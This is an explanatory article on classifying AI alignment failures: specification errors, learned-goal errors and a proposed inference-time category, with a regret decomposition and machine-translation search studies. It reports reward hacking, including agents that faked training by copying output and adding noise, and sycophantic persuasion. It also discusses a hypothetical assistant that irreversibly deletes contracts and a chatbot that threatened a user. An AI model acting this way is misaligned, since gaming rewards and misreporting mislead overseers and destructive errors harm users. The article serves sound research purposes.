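# Inference-time failure as a third category of AI alignment failure, beside specification errors and learned-goal errors

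## What are specification errors and learned-goal errors?

AI alignment is the field of research on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. When a system does something else, researchers usually explain it in one of two ways. Either the developers specified the wrong goal, which is a specification error, or they specified the right goal and the system learned a different one, which is a learned-goal error. In both cases the system has the wrong goal. A possible third kind, inference-time failure, would cover harm from a system that has the right goal but goes wrong in carrying it out.

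### Training, reward and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples to improve the network's score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers of general-purpose models first train them on huge quantities of text, images or audio, then refine them, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or takes an action, and the result receives a numerical score called the reward. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical result. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

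Training produces a policy, a rule stored in the weights that takes what the system has observed so far and returns an action. Inference is running the trained model, as when someone asks it to plan a trip. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training has ended, a model's output no longer depends on the training objective. The reward shaped the weights, but the weights and the incoming information now determine what the system does. Even a flawless reward function therefore leaves open how the policy will behave in situations that training did not cover.

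A running system can search, which means generating candidate answers or plans and choosing among them by a score. It can also plan, which means turning a goal into a sequence of actions, often by searching over possible plans. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation. Developers build a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it memory, a loop in which to act, and tools such as a web browser or a command line.

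A coding assistant might fix a bug in several steps. The scaffold gives the model the error message, the model drafts several repairs, a tool runs the tests on each, and the scaffold keeps the repair that passes the most tests. Training is over and the weights don't change, but a mistake can still enter at several points, from reading the error message to running the command that overwrites the file.

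### Specification error: the boat race

In a specification error, the reward, training data or instructions ask for something other than what the developers intended. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

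The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning process worked well here, since the agent became very good at what the reward measured. DeepMind (2020) explained the failure more technically. The points for targets acted as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the reward equals the change in some fixed rating of the situation. Under such a reward, a boat that gains by moving from one place to another loses the same amount on the way back, so a closed loop earns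 nothing overall. The CoastRunners targets reappeared and gave points again, so the agent scored more by looping than by finishing the race.

Language models show the same kind of error, often because the reward is a person's approval. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people who judged them, but no more accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes agents whose task was to cut the running time of a training script. The agents copied the script's final output instead of running the script, then added noise to the parameters to simulate real training. Loose wording of the task explains the copying better than it explains the added noise.

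Names for this category in the literature include reward misspecification and goal misspecification. "Specification gaming" and "reward hacking" usually refer to a system's behaviour when it exploits the gap.

### Learned-goal error: the coin

In a learned-goal error, the specification was adequate in training, but the system learned a different goal that shows up in new situations. This is usually called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) provided the first empirical demonstrations. The best known uses a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

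The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward during training, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

The usual summary of the experiment, that the agent learned to go right, is a good approximation but perhaps incomplete. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than a policy that ignored coins entirely would have. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably.

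A system may earn low reward in a new setting because of a learned-goal error or because it simply breaks down. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability that an observed course of action, τ, came from an agent pursuing some reward function, p_agt(τ), with the probability that it came from a "device", a policy with no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that the behaviour looks aimed at a goal other than the one the designers rewarded.

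*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds the further condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Its main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, the agent can follow an expert bot that knows the order. When paired instead with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigates skilfully, but it follows that bot and is penalised repeatedly. This is goal misgeneralization. When the agent's view is flipped upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. The capability failure hurts the score less, since standing still or moving at random would usually earn 0 or 1, while following the wrong bot earns a large negative score.

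All this assumes that a trained network has something worth calling a goal. Brown and Young (2026) tested a version of that assumption in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects, and then placed them in mazes with two objects to choose between. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score for each object should predict the agent's choices. For about 90 percent of the held-out pairs, scores fitted to the rest of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. The result suggests that learned goals are more than a metaphor, though these are toy mazes and consistent choice is a modest notion of a goal.

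### A pair that is still standard

The boat and coin agents were small networks playing simple games, unlike today's systems that write software or operate a computer, but researchers still use the two categories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents them as the two general ways in which reward maximisation may produce misaligned agents, and notes that both can happen at once. Bengio and colleagues use the same pair to explain how misalignment arises, with the coin as their example of the second. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies both terms to agents built on language models, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a work of philosophy, discusses the same two concerns. Other authors add categories or classify failures differently, but newcomers are most likely to meet this division.

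The terms outer and inner alignment largely overlap with these two categories. Hubinger and colleagues introduced them for cases where training produces a network that itself runs a search guided by its own objective. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means matching the network's objective to the training objective. Specification errors are failures of outer alignment. Learned-goal errors correspond to failures of inner alignment only if inner alignment is read broadly, as many writers now do, to include cases like the coin experiment, where the agent behaved as if it had a different goal but was not shown to contain a search procedure with an explicit objective.

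The distinction between the two depends on how they are defined. Richard Ngo's post *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers three framings, the first based on behaviour. It considers a policy that scores well in training, then behaves competently but undesirably when placed in a new environment without retraining. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one. As expected, this test classifies the circling boat as an outer failure and the coin agent as an inner one. But when the new environment is very different from the old, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it, and the classification depends on which is chosen.

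Ngo's refinement instead classifies failures by cause. Outer failures come primarily from wrong training rewards, while inner failures come primarily from inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one pattern rather than another when both fit the data. One could measure this by how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The coin agent is harder to classify this way. All its rewards were correct, which points to inductive bias. But a small change to the training levels largely fixed the problem, and Ngo considers a failure clearly outer if it traces back to a few easily corrected training datapoints.

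The second full framing, which Ngo mostly uses, treats goals as representations inside the network and concerns how far different rewards would have prevented the bad ones. The third, which Ngo calls fairly speculative, extends the idea to systems that keep learning after deployment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also divides failures by cause. It distinguishes incorrect training inputs from flawed model cognition with other origins, and warns that the two may be hard to separate cleanly. Its example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views, has possible causes of both kinds. Raters may have rewarded agreement, and some part of the model may infer the user's opinion, which then influences the answer.

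### A case that fits neither

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete the old drafts in the folder reports/2025/old. The assistant has exactly the same goal as the user, which is to delete those drafts and keep everything else. It lists the directories, misreads a long path in the output, and deletes reports/old, which holds the only copies of several signed contracts.

The instruction was clear, and we can assume that training rewarded the assistant for following such instructions and penalised it for losing files that users wanted to keep, so there was no specification error. The deletion doesn't reveal a different goal either. Losing the contracts served no goal the assistant was pursuing, and if it had read the path correctly, it would have deleted the drafts and left the contracts alone. In the coin experiment, the rival goal "go right" explains the behaviour across many runs, but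 no rival goal explains this deletion.

The fault in this case was a false belief about which folder a path named, which the assistant formed while it was running. Ngo's first framing places incompetent behaviour outside both kinds of misalignment, and the case could be classed there. But calling it incompetence explains little, since the assistant understood the request, found its way around the file system and issued a valid command. The misreading could also be traced to training, since better training might have made the assistant more careful with paths. But almost any mistake by a trained system can be traced to training, and if all of them counted as learned-goal errors, the category would no longer pick out wrong goals.

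## Where do existing taxonomies put a failure that happens under the right goal?

Most published taxonomies of AI failure have a place for an assistant that deletes the wrong folder while pursuing the right goal, but they differ over what to call the failure and whether it counts as misalignment. The choice has practical consequences because some documents name such failures but don't address them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, recognises "mistakes" as an area of risk but leaves them out of scope because they are expected to cause severe harm less often than misuse or misalignment.

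The test case is the assistant that misreads a path and deletes reports/old, which contains signed contracts, instead of the drafts in reports/2025/old. Because it matters for some of the schemes, we also assume that the listing showed the paths correctly, so the assistant had the information it needed to pick the right folder, but that it had no indication that these were the only copies of the contracts.

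### Schemes that divide misalignment in two

In a box on misalignment, Bengio and colleagues treat both standard categories as ways a model can acquire a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The assistant has no such goal, so neither category applies.

The deletion clearly belongs in the same document's separate section on reliability, meaning how far a system functions as its developer or user intended. That section sorts documented problems into hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, tool use failure, and miscoordination or conflict between agents. One example of tool use failure is an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The deletion fits under tool use failure too, although misreading a path could also count as a basic reasoning failure. The chapter on malfunctions is divided into reliability and loss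 of control, and it discusses misalignment under loss of control.

The boundary is less firm than this layout suggests. In the main text, a misaligned system is one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and this definition doesn't mention goals. Misreading one path is hardly a propensity, but an assistant that regularly misreads long paths does have a propensity to do things its users don't want. Bengio and colleagues also describe an early chatbot that threatened a user, and call it misaligned in the sense that no one intended its outputs, as was true of the deletion.

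Grey and Segerie ask whether we told the system the right thing to do (specification failures) and whether the system is even trying to do the right thing (generalization failures). Their third part covers instrumental subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, which a system might develop in pursuit of any goal, though they note that researchers often treat these as a sub-problem of generalization. The deletion falls outside all three parts because the user told the assistant the right thing, the assistant was trying to do it, and it developed no troublesome subgoal.

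It reappears much later in Grey and Segerie's text, under "accidents". They class accidents, along with competitive races and corporate indifference, as a risk amplifier, which makes other risks more likely or more severe. Accidents include harm from insufficient capabilities, missing information, coding errors and inadequate testing. Among the examples are the failed O-ring seal on the space shuttle Challenger and a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of a reward while a language model was being trained, so that the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could. By the definitions used here, the flipped sign is a specification error, since the reward favored the opposite of what the developers wanted. The category mixes engineers' failures with the system's own, provided nobody meant any harm.

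Some organisations define misalignment broadly enough to include the deletion. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that OpenAI and the evaluation group METR now use operational definitions that count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. Großmann objects to the related habit of inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. If people work out what they intended only after the event, they can call almost any harm unintended, and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure. Großmann would judge a system against a target fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time.

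That standard doesn't excuse the assistant. The user named the folder beforehand, so calling the deletion unintended doesn't rely on hindsight. It remains open whether a system is misaligned when only its behaviour departs from the target, or whether its objective has to depart from it too.

### Schemes with a place for capability

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, proposed a narrower definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Researchers now usually call this intent alignment. An aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, because the definition covers its motives and not its knowledge or ability. Christiano meant to separate this one problem from the larger task of building AI that works well. Grey and Segerie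 also take their definition from Christiano, so the deletion doesn't count as an alignment failure under it, because the assistant was trying to do what the user wanted.

The definition of intent alignment excludes this failure but doesn't name it. Vladimir Mikulik did so in a short 2019 note, "2-D Robustness". Robustness means that a system keeps working well when conditions differ from those in training, and Mikulik divided it along two axes: whether the system's objective carries over to the new conditions, and whether its capabilities do. The agent that ran past the coin kept its capabilities but pursued the wrong objective. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when researchers flipped its view had lost its capabilities instead. Shah and colleagues similarly describe goal misgeneralization as a specific form of robustness failure.

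The deletion belongs on the capability axis, but both axes concern a change of conditions between training and use, and the deletion might not result from such a change. An assistant might have handled thousands of similar paths in training, misread a few of them, and then made the same kind of error here.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 diagram of alignment concepts combines intent alignment with the two kinds of robustness. It uses the following definitions:

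- A system is **impact aligned** if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- Its **behavioural objective** is the goal it appears to be optimising for. Formally, this is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, would recover.
- It is **intent aligned** if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned.
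- A training objective is **outer aligned** if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.
- A system is **objective robust** if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the objective on which developers trained it. **Inner alignment** is the same condition for a system that runs its own search with an explicit objective.
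- A system is **capability robust** if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in deployment and in unfamiliar situations.

Arrows connect the concepts, and each arrow is an implication:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The arrows mean that solving the problems on the left is enough to solve the problem on the right, though there may be other ways to solve it. Outer and inner alignment together are therefore enough only for intent alignment. A developer who has prevented both specification errors and learned-goal errors still needs capability robustness to be sure that the system does no harm.

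The assistant's behavioural objective is to delete the drafts and keep everything else. The best possible policy for that objective would have left the contracts alone, so the assistant is intent aligned. But it destroyed the contracts, so it is not impact aligned. If intent alignment and capability robustness together guarantee impact alignment, then the deletion must be a failure of capability robustness.

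But the definition of capability robustness sets no standard for performing "well". Suppose the assistant handles 9,999 of every 10,000 deletions correctly, but one of its errors destroys the contracts. It still performs well on its objective by any ordinary standard, so the guarantee fails unless performing well means never making a seriously harmful error. The guarantee holds under that stricter reading, but capability robustness then becomes little more than a name for the absence of serious failures under the right goal, and it doesn't help explain how they happen.

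### What the system knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks into four areas by what drives them, so that risks in the same area call for similar countermeasures. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault. According to the paper, the four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk, and many real cases will be mixtures. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

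By these short definitions, the deletion is a mistake. It closely resembles the paper's example of an agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. A mistake must also involve a short sequence of outputs that directly causes the harm. A single delete command meets that condition, but an agent that gradually corrupted a database over several hours of work on a legitimate task might not. That agent wouldn't have caused the harm knowingly either, so its case may fall between the areas, as the authors allow.

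The short definitions depend on what it means for an AI system to know something, and the authors say they use the word very broadly. Under their fuller definition, which refers to reasons instead of knowledge, a system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for **intrinsic reasons** that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The factor counts even if a language model cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to predict it.

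**Extrinsic reasons** lie in the outside environment. In the paper's example, an assistant makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the assistant did not have.

The deletion has reasons of both kinds. Nobody told the assistant that the contracts had no other copy, so that reason is like the funeral. But the correct folder path was in the assistant's context, the text a model can read at a given moment. If a probe could recover that path from the model's internal activity when it issued the command, then the assistant "knew" which folder was right in this expansive sense. The paper also counts flawed cognition as an intrinsic reason, and it includes beliefs as well as internal goals under that heading. Read literally, the test may well classify the deletion as misalignment.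 If the directory tool had truncated the long path before the assistant saw it, the same deletion would count as a mistake.

A planning bias stored in the weights is a clearer case. Suppose training left the assistant with a tendency to drop the middle of long paths, or to skip the check before an irreversible command. This tendency meets every condition of the test because it is part of the system, researchers could use it to predict the errors, and the designers would not endorse it. A footnote supports this reading by extending misalignment to cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias. So does the paper's first example of misalignment, a system that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. The suggested cause is a part of the model that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. The example does not require the system to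 have a goal of harming anyone.

The test counts the planning bias as misalignment, but the bias fits neither of the two possible sources the paper names, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. We can assume that the developers rewarded careful handling of files, which rules out specification gaming, and the assistant still has the user's goal, which rules out goal misgeneralization.

One way to remove the conflict is to let goal misgeneralization cover every bad habit that training leaves behind, but then the term would no longer refer specifically to wrong goals. Another is to count only reasons that involve goals as intrinsic, but that would exclude the biased lending system. The difficulty is in distinguishing misalignment from ordinary error.

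### Schemes that name execution

Earlier work on accidents covered more of the failures that can happen under a correct objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, grouped five research problems by their origin. Harmful side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. Oversight problems arise when people could evaluate the right objective but it is impractical to do so often. Unsafe exploration and changes in conditions after training can cause harm even under a correct objective, because the system acts on imperfect beliefs. The deletion most resembles these last two problems, since a false belief caused it. But the 2016 paper attributed such beliefs to poor training data or an inadequate model, and had no separate heading for errors in search or planning while a system runs.

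Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, build on that paper and name execution as a separate source of failure. They first define a specification defect. Let G_S(π) be the value of a policy π by the criterion the designers specified, and G_H(π) its value by the standard people actually hold. A defect exists when at least one policy that maximises G_S is unacceptable to those people. The instruction in the test case has no such defect, since every policy that fully satisfies it deletes the drafts and keeps the contracts.

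They also prove a limit on how much harm a slightly wrong specification can do. Suppose that G_S and G_H never differ by more than ε for any available policy. Let π_S be a policy that maximises G_S, and π_H one that maximises G_H. Then:

G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + ε ≤ G_S(π_S) + ε ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the bound on the difference, and the middle step holds because π_S maximises G_S. So a system that maximises the specified criterion loses at most 2ε by the human standard, and loses nothing if the specification is perfect, because ε is then zero.

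This guarantee covers only a system that maximises the criterion. If the running system falls short of the best possible G_S by δ, the same steps give a limit of 2ε + δ. In the test case the specification is sound, so the loss of the contracts comes entirely from δ. So does the failure of the agent that ran past the coin, which also scored badly on a correct reward. The inequality can be used to distinguish specification errors from other failures, but not a wrong learned goal from poor execution of the right one.

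Sienicki and Sienicki argue that investigators should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction rather than automatically blame the objective, because a learned policy need not maximise the criterion that developers used in training. They also note that an unexpected action does not prove that the system acquired a different objective. The deletion goes under execution. The planning bias is harder to place because the assistant learned it in training but it causes harm during execution, so "interaction" may be the best available label.

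*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a case very close to the deleted folder. An agent with permission to fix a storage overflow runs a command that deletes the production database. The paper calls this "task drift" if the agent has abandoned the repair and adopted data destruction as its aim, and "capability misuse" if it is still trying to free up space. Capability misuse means using a legitimate capability for an action that does not serve the task. Deleting the contracts is capability misuse in this sense.

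The paper counts both task drift and capability misuse as alignment failures, the first a violation of "task alignment" and the second of "action alignment". Christiano's definition would exclude the storage agent that kept its objective, but this framework includes it under action alignment. That category covers any action that goes beyond what the objective authorised, so it would include both an agent that misread a path and one that judged the database to be expendable.

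*The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on value misalignment in language-model agents, distinguishes a system's reliability from its alignment with human values. But it uses the term "system-driven value misalignment" for errors an agent inherits from a faulty component elsewhere in the system. A directory tool that returned the wrong path could cause such an error.

Taxonomies built from the logs of agents at work can also classify the deletion. *AgentRx* (2026) includes failures in which the "goal is correct". *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) assigns each failure to a stage such as planning or execution. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lists alignment as one heading beside tool use and logic.

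### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, have long classified the errors that people make while pursuing the right goal. The best-known scheme, by the psychologist James Reason, author of *Human Error* (1990), compares what a person did with what they intended.

In a **slip**, the plan is adequate but the action goes wrong, often because attention fails, as when someone presses the button beside the right one. In a **lapse**, the person forgets a step or loses track of the plan. In a **mistake**, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the goal. The person may have applied a familiar rule where it doesn't fit, or reasoned from an incomplete understanding of a new situation. In a **violation**, the person deliberately departs from a rule or safe procedure, usually without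 wishing to cause damage.

The deletion looks like a slip, but it can also be classed as a mistake, depending on how specifically we describe the assistant's intention. Reason's slips include perceptual confusions, in which a person takes one thing for another that resembles it, and reports/old looks rather like reports/2025/old. But if the assistant planned to delete reports/old because it believed the drafts were there, then it carried out its plan exactly and the plan was based on a false belief, which would make the deletion a mistake.

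Small changes to the case would make the error easy to classify. If the assistant noted the correct path in its reasoning but typed a different one, the error would be a slip. If it read the path correctly at the start of a long task but lost track of it forty steps later, the error would be a lapse. If it knew that company rules required a backup before any deletion but skipped the backup to save time, the error would be a violation.

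Reason's distinctions among choosing a plan, keeping track of it and carrying it out apply to an assistant that works in steps. They come from research on human attention and memory, and a language model may fail from different causes, but the distinctions don't depend on the causes. They are also finer than any in the alignment schemes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, uses "mistake" for harm that a system causes unknowingly, which covers Reason's slips and lapses as well as his mistakes. Reason took the goal as given and classified the ways of failing to reach it, which most alignment taxonomies leave in a single group because they subdivide only the ways of having a wrong goal.

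| Scheme | Dividing question | Place of the deleted folder |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Does the model have a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions? | A reliability problem, most likely tool use failure |
| Grey and Segerie | Did we ask for the right thing, and is the system trying to do it? | An accident, which they class as a risk amplifier |
| OpenAI's and METR's definitions, as Großmann reports them | Was the behaviour unintended? | Misalignment |
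| Christiano's intent alignment | Is the system trying to do what the person wants? | Outside alignment |
| Mikulik's two axes | Did the objective or the capabilities fail to carry over to new conditions? | Capabilities, if the conditions were new |
| Hubinger's diagram | Which condition for impact alignment is missing? | Capability robustness |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, short definitions | Did the system know that it was causing unintended harm? | A mistake |
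| The same paper, fuller test | Did the harm have an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse? | Possibly misalignment; clearly so for a planning bias in the weights |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Does the problem come from the objective, from oversight or from learning? | Closest to problems that arise under a correct objective |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Does the failure come from specification, learning, execution or their interaction? | Execution |
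| *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* | Has the agent's governing objective shifted? | Capability misuse, a failure of action alignment |
| Reason's error types | Did the action, the memory or the plan fail, or did the person break a rule on purpose? | A slip, or a mistake if the false belief was part of the plan |

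## What would make a failure an inference-time failure?

"Inference-time failure" could mean a failure that appears while a trained system is running, or a failure caused by how the running system searches, plans or uses tools. The first meaning covers every failure of a deployed system. For example, the agent that ran past the coin did so during inference, with its weights fixed, but it failed because it had learned the wrong goal. Only the second meaning can define a category separate from specification errors and learned-goal errors. Applying it requires evidence about what caused a failure as well as when it happened.

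### Time and cause

Engineers who work on dependable computers already distinguish when a failure occurs from what caused it. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, so a programmer's mistake during development may not cause a failure until the system is in use.

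In the deleted folder example, the failure is the loss of the contracts, and the error is the assistant's false belief about the path. The fault is whatever made the assistant misread the listing. A log would show when the deletion happened, but finding the fault takes an investigation, and the investigators may have to settle for a judgement, as the word "adjudged" implies.

Some work on agents instead sorts failures by when they become apparent. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans that language models write, separates immediate failures, which block the next action, from latent failures, which give no sign when they occur. An agent that tries to chop something before fetching the knife fails immediately and can make a new plan. A latent failure breaks no precondition, and if it is also irreversible, no recovery strategy helps. The deletion was latent, since the command ran normally,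 and it was also irreversible. This distinction is useful for designing safeguards, but it doesn't identify inference-time failures, because an agent with a wrong goal can also do permanent damage without triggering an error.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, such as overlooking a critical input. These flaws suggest hypotheses about why the agent went wrong. An observer may see that the assistant overlooked part of a path without knowing whether better planning would have saved the contracts.

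### Dividing the loss

A small piece of algebra makes the second meaning more precise. Let V(a) be the value of an option a by the standard that the developers or users intend. Four options matter:

- a_V is the best option by V.
- a_S is the best option by the specification.
- a_G is the best option by the goal the system learned.
- a_out is the option the system chose.

Then:

V(a_V) − V(a_out) = [V(a_V) − V(a_S)] + [V(a_S) − V(a_G)] + [V(a_G) − V(a_out)]

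The left side is the regret, the value lost because the system did not take the best available action. The equation always holds because V(a_S) and V(a_G) cancel on the right. The brackets are, in order, the specification loss, the learned-goal loss and the inference loss.

Suppose a traveller wants a cheap and convenient flight, and a direct afternoon flight would be worth 10 to them. The developers told the booking system to find the lowest fare, which today is for a flight with a long stopover, worth 7. In training, one airline always had the lowest fare, and the system learned to book that airline. That airline's best flight today is worth 4. While booking, the system misreads the calendar and buys a ticket for the wrong day, worth 0. The total regret of 10 consists of a specification loss of 3, a learned-goal loss of 3 and an inference loss of 4.

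Now suppose the system reads the calendar correctly, but its search stops before it reaches the favoured airline, and it books the stopover flight worth 7. The inference loss is 4 − 7 = −3, so the search error helped, and the regret is only 3. Repairing the search would raise the regret to 6, because the system would then book the favoured airline's flight, worth 4.

An inference loss can be negative only if a_G, the best option by the learned goal, is not the best by V. When the goal is right, a_G is as good as a_V, so a search error can at best do no harm. A pure inference-time failure therefore has no specification or learned-goal loss, and all of its regret is inference loss. Many real failures will be mixed. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts the planning errors of language-model agents into six types, including misunderstanding the goal, and allows a single failed plan to contain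 several.

In this decomposition, "best" has to mean best in expectation, given the information the system had. Otherwise every piece of bad luck would count as an inference loss. Russell and Subramanian make the same allowance in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, where a perfectly rational agent maximises expected value but need not be omniscient. The directory listing showed the right path, so the best option on the assistant's information was to delete reports/2025/old, and the whole loss is an inference loss. If the tool had cut the path short, the best option might have been to look again, and the size of the inference loss would depend on how much reason the assistant had to do so.

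A learned-goal loss of zero in one situation also doesn't prove that the goal is right, because whether a goal is right depends on a range of situations. The coin agent's wrong goal caused no loss in its training levels.

The size of each loss also depends on the order in which the losses are measured. Here, the inference loss is the loss that poor inference causes in a system that already has its learned goal. In the booking example, buying a ticket for the wrong day causes an inference loss of 4, but the loss would have been 10 if the system had been aiming for the direct flight. Order also matters when engineers measure the parts of an ordinary program. Ng's lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning* give an invented example of a face-recognition system that is right 85 percent of the time. Replacing its components with perfect ones, one after another, raises accuracy to 85.1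 percent after background removal, 91 percent after face detection and eventually 100 percent. Each gain is measured with the earlier components already perfect, so a different order could give different gains.

### Search errors and model errors in translation

In most systems nobody can compute a_G, because there are too many options to check. Machine translation is an unusually clear exception. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and a search procedure looks for the most probable one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, the number of possible translations up to 20 pieces long exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems therefore usually use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step.

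Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, describe an exact search method, which is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. It first runs beam search to get a complete translation, then explores the alternatives. Because adding a word to a partial translation always lowers its probability, the method can abandon a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. The method is too slow for everyday use, but it let them count search errors, where the search misses the model's most probable translation, separately from model errors, where the model's most probable translation is a bad one.

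They tested a model by having it translate 2,169 sentences from English to German, and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one partial translation) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

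With perfect search, the system returned an empty translation for more than half the sentences. For almost all sentences longer than 40 word pieces, the model gave the highest probability to the empty translation. Stahlberg and Byrne write that the system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". If the model's probability stands in for the learned goal and BLEU for V, the inference loss of beam search is the BLEU score with perfect search minus the score with beam search, 2.1 − 30.3, or about −28 points.

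The model's flaw was a bias towards short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs were still far too short. But when they required exact search to match the length of the beam-search translation, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU on the subset of sentences they could process. The remaining search errors therefore made no measurable difference to quality at a fixed length.

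Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue instead that the models had learned a good deal about translation and that the mistake was the rule of picking the most probable output. They sampled translations from similar models in proportion to their probability. Among 1,000 samples for a sentence, the empty translation usually did not appear, and when it did, it was only about once. A model can spread its probability over thousands of reasonable translations, so that even the most probable translation is very improbable.

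They also tried a rule that uses the same weights but takes 30 samples and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. This rule is very unlikely to pick an empty output. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, it scored higher than beam search on average for language pairs with little training data (26.0 against 24.3 on the test sentences) but lower for English and German (34.4 against 37.1). *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the most probable output is a poor choice, but examines why, and whether searching for highly probable outputs can still be useful.

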